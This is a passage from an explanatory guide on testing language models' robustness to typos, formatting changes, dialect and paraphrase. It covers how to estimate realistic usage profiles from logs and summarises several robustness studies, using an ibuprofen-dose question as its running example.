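Musa and Williams give a weaker rule of this kind, which is to run every task at least once unless it is both rare and non-critical. One run may expose a broken fax function, but a correct answer to one question in Scots shows very little about whether the next answer will be correct.

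### Average use or the worst case

Some testers ignore frequency and search for the most damaging variant. There are two main arguments for this. First, attackers choose their inputs, so a wording that no ordinary user would type can become common once somebody finds that it works. Second, rare failures add up. If a service answers a billion queries a day and gets one in a million badly wrong, it fails badly a thousand times a day.

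The usual reply is that the worst variant may never occur in practice. Frankl and colleagues warn that a search may uncover many failures that occur at negligible rates in use, so finding and repairing them hardly improves the software. Suppose a chatbot has two faults, one affecting one query in 1,000 and the other one in 100 million. If a search exposes only the second, fixing it leaves users with practically the same number of wrong answers as before. However, the same paper includes cases in which searching for failures gives a more reliable program than testing by use, and testing by use loses its advantage if the usage profile is wrong.

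A search also gives only a lower bound on the damage. If it finds a misspelling that produces a dangerous dose, the worst case is at least that bad, but the search can miss worse variants, as the search through film reviews could.

The two kinds of test are easy to confuse when the searched-for variants look natural. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) separates randomly inserted punctuation from "human-like" noise, and puts the Adversarial Typo Attack in the second category. This attack adds common keyboard mistakes step by step to make the model fail. Each mistake may well be human-like, but someone who mistypes the ibuprofen question doesn't keep trying errors until the model gives the wrong dose. Accuracy under such an attack is therefore a poor guide to accuracy with ordinary typing errors.

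The argument about attackers is the stronger of the two. If a chatbot must refuse to explain how to make a weapon, the test should measure the worst case, because people will keep rewording the request until something works. The argument about rare failures is a reason to estimate how often they happen in use, which a search for the worst variant can't do. Someone asking about ibuprofen wants a correct answer, so average accuracy, accuracy by group and the rate of dangerous answers matter more than the worst variant a search can find.

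### Estimating a usage profile from logs

A company that already runs a chatbot can estimate the frequencies from its logs. Here is the procedure for typing errors, again with invented numbers:

1. Draw a random sample of 10,000 prompts.
2. Run a spell-checker over them. It flags 1,500 prompts, or 15%.
3. Have people read 200 of the flagged prompts. They find real typing errors in 80 of them, or 40%. The rest are false alarms, such as drug names missing from the dictionary.
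4. Have people read 400 of the unflagged prompts as well. They find errors that the spell-checker missed in 8 of them, or 2%.
5. Combine the results: 15% × 40% + 85% × 2% = 7.7%.
6. Add an interval for chance variation in the samples. Here the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 9%.

The spell-checker's figure of 15% is about twice the corrected one. More than half of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged prompts, where each error found stands for about 21 others. Reading more unflagged prompts would narrow the interval fastest.

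The sample also has to be free of artificial repeats, because otherwise one misspelt question sent ten times would count as ten typing errors. On Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models, people often send the same prompt again to see how a new pair of models answers it. According to Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, removing prompts that the same user had repeated on the same day raised the share of unique prompts from 65% to 80%.

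People who read the prompts should also separate careless wording from missing information. In *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026) studied how more than 900 programming students wrote prompts for a code-writing model and found that the most common mistakes involved leaving out key details. Such prompts are also worth testing, but like the ibuprofen question without "in a day", they don't belong in a profile of meaning-preserving variants.

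### PromptSet and the typos in developers' prompts

The best-documented estimate of this kind is for prompts inside computer programs. *PromptSet* (Pister, Paul and colleagues, 2024) collected 61,448 different prompts from open-source Python code on GitHub. A spell-checker found nearly 28,000 apparent errors in the English ones. Many were names or programming terms, and removing capitalised words and words with underscores left 16,989. Two researchers checked 200 of these by hand and judged 33% to 40% to be real mistakes. *PromptSet* therefore estimates that about one prompt in eight contains a typo.

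Between 33% and 40% of 16,989 is roughly 5,600 to 6,800 real errors. About 84% of the 57,981 prompts longer than ten characters, or about 48,800, were in English. That gives 11 to 14 errors per 100 English prompts, which is consistent with one in eight (12.5%).

However, this is the number of errors per prompt, which equals the share of prompts with an error only if no prompt has more than one. If the affected prompts had 1.5 errors each on average, only about one in twelve prompts would be affected. The figure may also be too low, because a spell-checker can't detect "form" in place of "from", and the filter removed every misspelling that began with a capital letter.

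The range of 33% to 40% presumably reflects the difference between the two readers. Because the hand check covered only 200 words, each percentage also has a sampling error of about 7 points either way. The true share of real mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 47%, which would mean 9 to 16 errors per 100 prompts.

Pister and colleagues did check for omissions at an earlier stage. Their software found no prompts in 56,030 of the files it had downloaded. The team read 200 of those files and found prompts in 36, which suggests that the software missed prompts in about 10,000 files, compared with the 37,112 in which it found them. If the missed prompts differ from the rest, the typo rate could differ as well.

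PromptSet's main limitation for a usage profile is that it counts every prompt once. A typo in a popular app's system prompt, which reaches the model each time somebody uses the app, therefore counts the same as a typo in an abandoned student project that may never run again. A company that wants to know how often its model receives misspelt instructions should weight each prompt by the number of times its programs send it.

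Spaces and line breaks at the end of a prompt were more common than typos. They occurred in 30% of the developers' prompts and in 15.5% of a separate collection of messages that developers had typed to ChatGPT. Some may be deliberate, because programs often join a prompt to other text, but they are still worth testing under the ranking rule. If they were as harmful as typos but had half the flip rate, they would still rank higher, because they were more than twice as common (30% compared with 12.5%).

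### How people write to chatbots

Developers' prompts are a poor guide to what patients type on a phone. Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025) provide a closer match in *WaLLM*. They ran a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp and coded a sample of the questions by hand. Spelling errors appeared in 9% of the typed questions, and 11% were lists of keywords instead of sentences. Health was the largest topic, at 28%. About 9% of the questions depended on something earlier in the conversation.

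The service had only 96 users, recruited through personal contacts in Pakistan, Sudan and African diaspora communities in the United States, and 6% of them, about six people, sent 80% of the questions. The 9% figure therefore depends mostly on how well those six people spell, and its similarity to the PromptSet estimate may be a coincidence. A confidence interval that treated every question as independent would be far too narrow.

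The largest public collections of chats are WildChat, which gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to share their conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with a million conversations from a website that offered many models. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran a grammar checker over 1,000 conversations from the two collections. Real users scored 9.17 on the paper's measure of errors, which counts automatic flags. Most of the spell-checker's flags in PromptSet were false alarms, so we can't infer from this score how many prompts contain a typing error.

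Liu and colleagues also had language models play the users in the same situations. Four of the six simulations that relied on instructions alone scored only 2 to 3, and all six wrote at least twice as many words per conversation as real people did. GPT-5.2 with a generic persona came close to the real average, at 9.91, but its errors were distributed differently across conversations. UserLM, a model trained on WildChat to imitate users, matched the real distribution best. A company with no logs of its own should not estimate typo rates just by asking a chatbot to write like a typical user.

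Musa suggests taking frequencies from an earlier release or a similar system. For a new chatbot, the obvious source is transcripts from human customer service, though people write differently to humans than to chatbots. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) used a model to grade messages to human agents and to chatbots at Amazon from 1 to 5. Messages to humans scored 5.3% higher on grammar and 14.5% higher on politeness, with no significant difference in how informative or clear they were. A profile based on transcripts from human customer service would probably contain too few errors and too few blunt, shortened questions.

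### People and prompts missing from the logs

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat's volunteers with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and found that WildChat contains too many heavy users. It also contains large batches of prompts with identical templates, apparently sent by programs. Simple factual questions, the category that includes the ibuprofen question, fell from 62% to 49% of conversations in Copilot during the six months studied, and from 32% to 17% in WildChat over a longer period. A profile based on WildChat would therefore give such questions too little weight.

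A profile can go out of date as new users arrive. In the Copilot data, the length of users' sentences, which Hicke and Tomlinson use as a measure of complexity, rose by roughly half across all users, but individual users changed by only 6% to 10%. Most of the shift came from new users who wrote differently from earlier ones, so a company that starts to attract a different group of users has to estimate its profile again.

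Privacy rules remove some of the detail. Microsoft's software deleted personal information from the Copilot conversations before the analysis, and each published result combines data from more than 200 users. A group that made up 1% of a sample of about 12,000 users would have about 120 members, too few to report separately. If staff aren't allowed to read messages, they can't check a detector's mistakes by hand and would have to test it on public conversations, which may differ from their own users' conversations.

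Researchers' own filters can have a similar effect. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat, excludes any that the model refused at once or that were tagged as adversarial, explicit or too ambiguous to classify, and samples 100,000 of the rest. A usage profile based on that sample would omit most attacks and perhaps some of the most garbled questions. Selecting only English conversations may also exclude dialect speakers, if the language detector doesn't classify "Whit's the maximum dose o ibuprofen I can tak in a day?" as English.

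People who tried a chatbot, got poor answers and left are the hardest to count. On WhatsApp, 17 of the 96 users (18%) had only one session, and they sent just 22 of the 5,671 typed questions (0.4%). Their reasons for leaving are unknown, and some may have had no more questions. But if the chatbot misunderstood their way of writing, the log contains very few examples of it.

This bias affects the ranking rule. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new users write in a dialect, that half of them give up after a bad answer, and that everyone else stays. The dialect's share of the remaining users falls from 10% to 5.3%, and the more of its writers the model drives away, the lower its priority becomes. Counting only each user's first message avoids part of the problem, because it gives everyone equal weight and includes people who never came back. It still misses people who never tried the service. To find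 out how they write, a tester would have to recruit some of them and ask them to write the ibuprofen question in their own words.

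## Typing errors and formatting changes

People misspell words mainly because a finger slips ("maximim" for "maximum") or because they don't know the spelling ("ibuprofin" for "ibuprofen"). The simplest typo generators replace a randomly chosen letter with any other letter, which imitates neither kind of error and makes "maxqmum" as likely as "maximim".

There are 1,125 ways to replace one of the 45 letters in the ibuprofen question with a different letter. On a standard English keyboard, only 80 of these use the letter directly to the left or right of the correct one. The other 93% could not come from a finger slipping sideways to the next key. A test with many of these unlikely errors may make a model look worse than it is, because a misspelling like "maximim" probably appears in its training text more often than "maxqmum".

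### Where realistic errors come from

The oldest source is a list of common misspellings, such as "recieve" for "receive". HELM, a broad benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2022, included common misspellings and capitalisation changes among its mild perturbations, and scored each model on the worst case. People really make the errors on such lists, but the lists cover only words that many people misspell, so "ibuprofen" may well be missing.

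Edit histories give much longer lists of typos. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) compared successive versions of Wikipedia articles and, when an editor had replaced a word with another that differed by a single letter, recorded the pair as a typo and its correction. The resulting collection, WikiTypo, was drawn from 320,000 pages and has 15,000 typos for German, 14,900 for French, 9,370 for English, 8,200 for Spanish, 4,060 for Turkish and 3,300 for Hindi.

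The one-letter rule lets in some pairs that aren't typos. One of the team's examples is the German "hören" (hear) and "hörten" (heard), which differ in tense. The rule also excludes swapped letters, such as "teh" for "the", because the distance measure counts a swap as two edits. WikiTypo has few proper nouns because misspelt names rarely turn up in the edit histories, so the team had to use a keyboard model to put errors into a data set full of names.

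A keyboard model can damage any word, including one that no list contains. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built one called MulTypo for 12 languages. It works like this:

1. Multiply the number of words by the chosen typo rate and round the result. At a rate of 10%, the 13-word ibuprofen question gets one typo.
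2. Pick a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length. Skip one-letter words and numbers.
3. Pick a position in the word. The first letter is never chosen, and the last is twice as likely as the second.
4. Pick an edit. Replacing a letter, deleting one and swapping two neighbours each have a probability of 28.25%, and inserting a letter has 15.25%.
5. If more typos are due, halve that word's weight and start again from step 2.

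In step 4, a replacement or inserted letter must come from the key immediately to the left or right in the same keyboard row. Two letters can swap places only if a trained typist would type them with different hands. "Ibuprofen" can therefore become "ibuprofne", because the left hand types "e" and the right hand types "n", but not "ibuproefn", because the left hand types both "f" and "e".

To test whether MulTypo's typos look realistic, Zhao and colleagues showed at least 15 people per language 30 sentences, 15 with typos from MulTypo and 15 with typos from a naive generator that makes the same four kinds of edit but ignores the keyboard layout. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of the MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the naive ones. MulTypo scored significantly higher in 11 of the 12 languages and slightly lower in Arabic, with 6.0 against 6.6.

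People still found a third of the English MulTypo sentences unnatural, partly because some contained 40 or 70 typos per 100 words. The test also had no sentences with real human typos, so we don't know how natural people would find those. MulTypo models only physical keyboards, so it would be a poor guide to what patients type on a phone, where the keys are smaller and autocorrect can turn a typo into a different word.

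A keyboard model can't turn "ibuprofen" into "ibuprofin" in one step, because "e" and "i" are far apart on the keyboard. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) takes its rules for such mistakes from a 1997 study of how native speakers and learners misspell English. Its generator drops a letter from pairs such as "ck", doubles consonants, confuses "s", "c" and "z", and turns "ie" into "ei". It also mixes up vowels, with 60% of those confusions involving "a", "e" and "i", and adds some ordinary slips.

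The team used a language model to imitate beginners who spell English by the sounds of their own language. For a Polish speaker, "Translate the following line" became "Translejt de follouing lajn".

### The same error in "maximum" and in "ibuprofen"

Here is one possible result of each method for two words in the running example:

| Generator | "maximum" | "ibuprofen" |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard model | maximim | ibuprifen |
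| Spelling rules | meximum | ibuprofin |
| Random letters | maxqmum | ibuzrofen |

The errors in the two columns are about equally large, but the one in "ibuprofen" is riskier than the one in "maximum". Most readers could guess a missing "maximum" from "dose I can take in a day", but without "ibuprofen" the question could be about any medicine, so the model has to recognise the drug from the letters that remain. The harm from a typo depends on the drug as well as on the word's role in the sentence, because some drugs have very similar names. Quinine, which treats malaria, and quinidine, which treats irregular heartbeats, differ by two letters, while no common drug has a name that close to "ibuprofen".

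Some evidence suggests that models use both the surviving letters of a misspelled word and the rest of the sentence. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). A random letter or digit was then inserted into the part of the definition that mattered most to the answer. "Young", for example, became "youneg", which the tokenizer split into "you" and "neg". The test used only definitions that a model had answered correctly without a typo, so accuracy started at 100%. After one typo, it fell to 86% for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and to 95% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

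Tsuji and colleagues looked inside the models for units that respond to typos. They conclude that some layers repair a word from neighbouring fragments, while middle layers use the wider context. The units aren't specific to typos, since switching off the most responsive 0.5% in the smallest Gemma model lowered accuracy by 13 points with typos and by 16 points without them. The researchers never tested typos in unimportant words, so the study can't show how much the choice of word matters.

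A tester who places errors at random may miss the drug name. With the weights above, a single MulTypo error falls in "ibuprofen" about one time in seven, so there is a 22% chance that none of ten variants misspells the drug name. It is safer to generate errors in the drug name and errors elsewhere as separate groups, then weight the results by how often each occurs in the logs. Drug names are probably misspelled more often than their length suggests, because many people have never learned to spell them.

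### How much accuracy realistic typos cost

Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo to test 18 open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. The tasks were language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), two kinds of multiple-choice question, school maths and translation. They put typos in the questions and texts but left the instructions unchanged.

How much typos hurt accuracy depended heavily on the task. With 10 typos per 100 words, the Qwen models scored almost the same on language inference as they did without typos. On maths, their accuracy fell from about 40% on clean questions to about 27% with 70 typos per 100 words. The models had to finish each maths answer within 200 tokens, so some of the failures may be answers that were cut off.

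The paper concludes that larger models are more robust, but this depends on how one measures the loss. At the 10% rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its clean score and the largest lost 3.7%. In points, the unit used for the accuracy drop, their losses were almost equal. The smallest lost 2.4 points from a clean score of about 24, and the largest lost 2.3 points from about 61. The Qwen models don't show a steady trend with size by either measure.

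The two typo studies had different results for English. Zhao and colleagues found that English was among the languages with the smallest losses, while losses in Bengali and Russian were often much larger. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested nine older models and found larger losses in English than in most of the other five languages. On language inference, for example, one model lost 10.6 points in English and 3 to 8 points in the other languages.

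Their explanation is that the English errors fell on more important words. The English test had errors in almost twice as many verbs as the Spanish, German or French tests, and in more nouns. If that is right, the comparison reflects where WikiTypo's errors fall as much as how well models handle each language.

Zhao and colleagues also compared three generators directly. These are the maths scores of one model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, averaged over the languages that the generators share:

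| Typos per 100 words | Naive generator | WikiTypo | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 40 | 26.0% | 36.2% | 42.7% |
| 70 | 12.0% | 16.4% | 38.8% |

The model scored highest with MulTypo in 12 of 15 comparisons, which covered five tasks at three typo rates. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because similar ones appear in their training text. That is plausible, but MulTypo's typos may also do less harm because they are mild. MulTypo never changes a number or the first letter of a word, which makes a maths problem easier to read. WikiTypo's errors come from real people, yet they did far more damage at the highest rate, and some of them replace a word with one that means something else.

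The generators agree most at the lowest rate, which is also the closest to real use. Even at that rate, the choice of generator can affect scores. On one of the multiple-choice tests, the same model scored 43.4% with MulTypo and 37.8% with WikiTypo.

### Spelling errors in translation prompts

Schmidtová and colleagues instead asked whether errors in the instruction matter if the text it applies to stays intact. They took four prompts that translation systems had used in a 2024 competition, such as "Translate the following text from English to German." They added errors to the instruction but left the language names and the text to translate unchanged. Six models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters) then translated 500 segments for each of three language pairs: Czech and Ukrainian, German and English, and English and Chinese.

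The team made seven error profiles and measured how similar each damaged prompt was to the original, using a program that represents a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. They then calculated the correlation between this similarity and the quality of the translations:

| Error profile | What it changes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Random errors at any character | 0.77 |
| Phonetic | Spelling by sound | 0.75 |
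| Lazy user | Casual wording and spelling errors | 0.65 |
| Orthographic | Realistic spelling errors and slips | 0.49 |
| Learner | Simplified phrases and spelling errors | 0.44 |
| Register | Casual, shortened wording | 0.44 |
| Phrasal | Simplified or unidiomatic phrases | 0.18 |

A high correlation means that quality falls steadily as the prompt moves away from the original, but it doesn't measure how far quality falls. Suppose the similarity to the original goes from 1.0 to 0.9 to 0.8. If quality goes from 80 to 79 to 78, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the loss is only two points. If quality goes from 80 to 50 to 60, the correlation is only 0.65, although the loss is 20 to 30 points.

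The gap between 0.77 and 0.49 is therefore weak evidence that random noise does more harm than realistic misspelling. The chance of an error at each character also went up to 100% for the uniform profile but only 40% for the realistic one, and a wider range usually makes a trend easier to detect. The uniform profile isn't purely random either, because its errors include neighbouring keys. The maths scores above are a better comparison because their error rates are equal.

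Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that spelling errors hurt most and simplified phrases hurt little. The correlations support the claim about simplified phrases less clearly than the table suggests. The correlation of 0.18 for phrasal errors is an average over four prompts. Three had correlations between 0.30 and 0.59, and the fourth had −0.67, where some simplified versions worked better than the original. Without that prompt, the average would be 0.47 for phrasal errors and 0.43 for realistic spelling errors. The high correlation for phonetic errors is the best evidence that spelling matters.

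The choice of base prompt affected quality more than most realistic errors did, so a good prompt with a few mistakes could outperform a poor one with none. No base prompt was best for every model. GPT-4o-mini tended to do well with a prompt that used lines of "###" to separate its parts, but the other models often copied pieces of that prompt into their answers. Tests that add errors to only one base prompt may therefore reveal more about that prompt than about the effect of typos.

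Much of the drop in scores came from models adding remarks, repeating the source text or answering in the wrong language. In the samples the team read, the translations themselves had usually changed little. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, since its lower scores more often reflected worse translations. Some models translated correctly even when the instruction had become illegible to people, although Llama once tried to decode it as a cipher.

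That resilience probably won't carry over to the ibuprofen question. The translation prompts still contained the correctly spelt names of two languages and an undamaged text, which is enough for a model to guess the task. In "What is the maximum dose of ibuprofen I can take in a day?", the same 13 words serve as both the instruction and the material, so an error can destroy information that appears nowhere else.

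### Whether artificial noise predicts natural noise

All of these generators produce artificial noise, even when they draw on real mistakes. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) come closest to testing whether a model that does well on such noise also does well on the changes people make themselves, in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* They took tests in which a model reads a Wikipedia paragraph and answers questions about it, and replaced the paragraph with another version from the article's history while keeping the questions the same.

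These edits are natural because Wikipedia's editors made them for their own reasons, but they go far beyond typos to include rewritten sentences, added facts, deletions and vandalism. Even so, 16 older models lost at most 1.5% of their overall score on two versions of the SQuAD reading test. Most of the newer models in the same test lost less than 1.4%, although Falcon-7B lost 5.4% on one version.

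The losses look much larger on two "challenge" sets, at 4% to 28%. Wu and colleagues selected these questions because older models failed on them. They also chose which version of a paragraph to call the original by checking which choice produced more failures. The results show that newer models share many of the older models' weaknesses. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on one set. But because of how the questions were selected, the losses don't measure how often an ordinary edit causes a wrong answer.

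Where an edit was made mattered more than its type. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the answerable questions that a model got wrong, compared with 71.5% of those that all the older models still got right. This fits the argument about the drug name, that a change does more harm when it touches the part that determines the answer.

Wu and colleagues also trained models on 13 kinds of artificial noise, including swapped letters and deleted words. This made the models better at handling natural edits, sometimes more so than training on natural edits did. Artificial noise could also be used to predict which models lose the most performance under natural edits, but only if the same models lose the most under both. The training result doesn't show this, and Wu and colleagues leave the relationship between artificial and natural noise to future research.

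A company with logs of user prompts can check whether artificial typing errors lower its own model's accuracy as much as real ones do. Staff can collect 200 real prompts with typing errors, correct them by hand and run both versions. They can then add artificial errors to the corrected prompts, run those and compare the two drops in accuracy. If about 10% of the answers change between right and wrong, each drop will have a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so 200 prompts would reveal only a large difference between the drops.

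### Spaces, capitals, line breaks and quotation marks

Formatting changes are easier to produce than typos, because there is less to choose. Putting the ibuprofen question in lower case has exactly one result, and so does adding a space at the end. A tester can apply a handful of such changes to every question without drawing a sample. The harder part is to find out where each change comes from:

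| Change | What a user might do | What software might do |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Type everything in lower case or leave caps lock on | Capitalise the first word or convert the text to lower case |
| Spaces | Type two spaces or forget one after a comma | Leave a space at the end when joining pieces of text |
| Line breaks | Put the question on a separate line from the background | Break a sentence in the middle when someone copies it from a PDF |
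| Quotation marks | Quote a line from the medicine's leaflet | Put the whole message in quotation marks |

Users' habits vary from one prompt to the next, so the usage profile should include how often each habit occurs. A program usually formats every prompt the same way. The hospital program mentioned earlier, for example, puts quotation marks around every prompt, so the version with quotation marks should be the base prompt for that product, however rare they are elsewhere.

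Software can also remove changes before they reach the model. If a chat app deletes spaces at the end of a message, testing them wastes money. Testers should therefore check the final text the model receives, including anything the program adds before or after the user's words. The same check helps when interpreting published results. Brittlebench's largest losses came from putting five quotation marks on each side of the prompt. Hardly anyone would type these, but a faulty program could add them.

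Each test should change only one thing. The casual prompts that Schmidtová and colleagues wrote combine lower case with missing articles and shortened wording, as in "translate de - en", so their results can't isolate the effect of capitals. A test of capitals would compare the ibuprofen question with an identical one in lower case. Removing capitals can occasionally remove information too. "What dose does WHO recommend?" refers to the World Health Organization, but in lower case the question looks like a mistake.

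### Setting the error rate

Most generators let the tester choose how much text to damage, and many testers keep the default. NLPAug, a widely used Python library, damages 30% by default, and Wu and colleagues kept that setting for their artificial noise. If applied to words, that rate would damage about four of the 13 words in the ibuprofen question.

Real prompts contain far fewer errors. In the invented log sample used earlier to estimate a usage profile, 7.7% of prompts had a typing error. If every prompt had 13 words and each word had the same independent chance of an error, that chance would be 0.6%. NLPAug's default rate is about 50 times as high. MulTypo's 10% setting, the lowest that Zhao and colleagues tested, puts a typo in every prompt of this length.

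Setting the generator to 0.6% per word wouldn't work well either. More than nine in ten prompts would come out unchanged, so most of the test would repeat the base prompt. Errors also aren't independent, because a person who types one word carelessly is more likely to mistype the next. With a constant rate, fewer than 4% of the prompts with errors would have more than one, and the true share is probably higher.

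It is better to count the errors in each prompt in the log sample, test each number of errors separately, and weight the results. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Errors in the prompt | Share of prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 90% |
| One | 6.2% | 87% |
| Two | 1.1% | 84% |
| Three or more | 0.4% | 78% |

The weighted accuracy is 0.923 × 90% + 0.062 × 87% + 0.011 × 84% + 0.004 × 78% = 89.7%, so typing errors lower accuracy by 0.3 points in real use. A tester who put four errors into every prompt might report a drop of 12 points, 40 times as much.

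Testers should also check how many errors the generator actually made. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues set their generator to change 20% of the words, with a limit of four per text, but only 8% to 15% of the words in the finished test sets had errors. The limit explains part of the shortfall in longer texts. Also, a generator that works from a list can't change a word that isn't on it.

Longer prompts offer more chances for mistakes, so a company whose prompts vary widely in length should make separate tables for short and long prompts. If the profile changes, the company can reuse the accuracy figures as long as the model and the kinds of error stay the same. For example, if the share of prompts with errors doubled to 15.4%, with the kinds of error in the same proportions, the company could calculate the new estimate of 89.4% without running more tests.

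## Dialect, second-language English and paraphrases

The wording of "Whit's the maximum dose o ibuprofen I can tak in a day?" is intentional, unlike a typing error. The same is true of most paraphrases and of many sentences by people still learning English. To produce these variants, a tester has to know how particular groups of people form their sentences.

### Converting standard English by rule

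One way to make dialect text is to add grammatical features to standard English by rule. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, wrote 189 such rules for 50 dialects. One of them produces a passive that occurs in Singapore English:

1. Software labels every word's part of speech and its role in the sentence.
2. The rule looks for a passive verb with a named agent, as in "The patient was warned by the doctor".
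3. If there is one, the rule keeps the subject, inserts "give", moves the agent forward and puts the verb in its basic form, which gives "The patient give the doctor warn".
4. If there is none, the sentence stays as it was.

The features come from eWAVE, an online atlas in which specialists rated how common 235 grammatical features are in 77 varieties of English, including pidgins and creoles. Ziems and colleagues turned the ratings into probabilities:

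| eWAVE rating | Meaning | Chance that the rule applies where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pervasive or obligatory | 100% |
| B | Neither pervasive nor extremely rare | 60% |
| C | Exists, but extremely rare | 30% |
| D | Known to be absent | 0% |

The 60% and 30% have a weak basis. Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret, in the atlas's *Introduction*, use the same numbers as weights in an average:

pervasiveness = (A + 0.6 × B + 0.3 × C) / (A + B + C)

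Here A, B and C are the numbers of varieties with each rating. If a feature has five As, three Bs and two Cs, its pervasiveness is (5 + 1.8 + 0.6) / 10 = 74%. The editors say these weights are only one of many possible choices, and they warn that their contributors did not all use the same cutoffs between ratings. The 0.3 weight for a C does not mean that speakers use the feature in 30% of the sentences where it would fit, which would be a high rate for something "extremely rare".

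The ratings are more useful for choosing features than for deciding how often to apply them. The frequencies should come from text that speakers wrote. To test one dialect, a tester can start with the features rated A and add some rated B. The atlas also gives each feature's attestation, the share of varieties in which it occurs at all. A tester who can't run separate tests for many dialects could pick features with high attestation, since each covers more groups of users.

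### Features that don't belong together

Features that are each correct can still add up to a sentence that nobody would write. If a long message has ten places where a B-rated feature fits, and each place has an independent 60% chance of getting one, the message gets six features on average, and only about one message in 9,500 gets none. Real people vary far more, because the same person may write nearly standard English to a doctor and broad dialect to a friend. A generator can imitate this by first picking a level for the whole message, from no features to many, and then choosing features that the same speakers use.

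Ziems and colleagues also built an artificial dialect from every feature in their collection. It was useful for training models but would make a poor test, because no user writes that way. A single variety can also be too broad. Kortmann and colleagues point out that "Indian English" covers a huge and varied population, and that a variety's profile is unlikely to match any particular subgroup of its speakers.

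*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) includes a question for human judges about whether a text's use of the dialect sounds exaggerated, forced or stereotypical, for instance because it combines more dialect features than a real speaker would. A tester can ask speakers of the dialect the same question about each dialect variant, which would catch many of these problems.

### How speakers judged the rules

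Ziems and colleagues had 72 speakers of ten dialects check about 19,000 pairs of sentences and mark any change that looked ungrammatical. Of the 92 rules with enough examples to score, 74 were right more than 95% of the time. The speakers accepted whole converted questions less often, 82.7% of them in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English, where more rules apply to each question. If eight rules change a question and each is right 95% of the time, all eight will be right only 66% of the time.

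The speakers then corrected the questions they had rejected. BERT scored 77.2 out of 100 on the standard questions, 72.3 on the corrected Indian English ones and 70.8 on the uncorrected ones, so the rules exaggerated the loss by 1.5 points. The exaggeration could be larger, because the speakers edited the software's output rather than writing the questions from scratch.

BERT lost the most on these questions, almost 16 points, with Singapore English, which none of the 72 people spoke. Ziems and colleagues suspect the loss comes from two rules that apply very often in that dialect, one of which drops prepositions. The loss may therefore depend more on how often the rules are set to apply than on how people in Singapore write.

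The rules also cover only grammar. None of them could produce the Scots version of the ibuprofen question, because "whit", "o" and "tak" differ from standard English in spelling and pronunciation. Most grammatical features don't fit the question, which has no negative to double and no comparative to turn into "more higher". A rule for dropping "is", a feature of African American English, would give "What the maximum dose of ibuprofen I can take in a day?" But speakers who drop "is" elsewhere tend to keep it in "what's", so this variant may be wrong.

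### Dialect written by models

A language model can change spelling, vocabulary and tone as well as grammar, so it could write the Scots question in one step. It may also get the dialect wrong in ways that are hard to see in a single sentence. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, had three models write life stories in African American English and compared them with interviews of 272 native speakers. These are the counts per 10,000 sentences:

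| Feature | Speakers | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Double negative ("I don't never have no problems") | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Habitual "be" ("He be doing too much") | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |

The row for "ain't" is the most reliable, because the program that counted it made no mistakes on a hand-checked sample. Gemma used "ain't" three times as often as the speakers did, while GPT-4o-mini almost never used it. The program for double negatives was 97% accurate, so it could make 300 mistakes in 10,000 sentences, which is large compared with the 515 double negatives it counted. The program for habitual "be" was 99% accurate, so it could make 100 mistakes in the same number of sentences, more than any count in that row.

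The content of the stories was also a problem. In the samples that Dunlap and McCoy read, the models often wrote about single-parent homes, poverty and gangs. A model that only rewrites a medical question has less opportunity to add such themes, but it might still add slang or a chatty opening that the speaker would never use with a doctor.

*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Black Americans rated model-written text about the same as human-written text across many linguistic questions, and they could tell both from mainstream American English. The two results are compatible because a single text can sound natural even if the model uses a given feature far too often or too rarely across thousands of texts.

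A tester shouldn't choose a model to write dialect variants just because it understands dialect well. *DiaLLM* (2026) reports that alignment, one stage of training, barely changed models' scores on dialect benchmarks but visibly changed the dialect text they produced.

Test results can also depend on whether rules or a model reword the prompts. In *PARSE*, Lacalamita (2026) used both to reword requests for film recommendations and questions about privacy. Grammatical changes based on the Multi-VALUE rules had minimal effects on the answers of three small or older models, while dialect text written by a model shifted them significantly. This may be partly because a model rewrites more of the sentence. These shifts are not drops in accuracy, since a different list of films is not a wrong answer.

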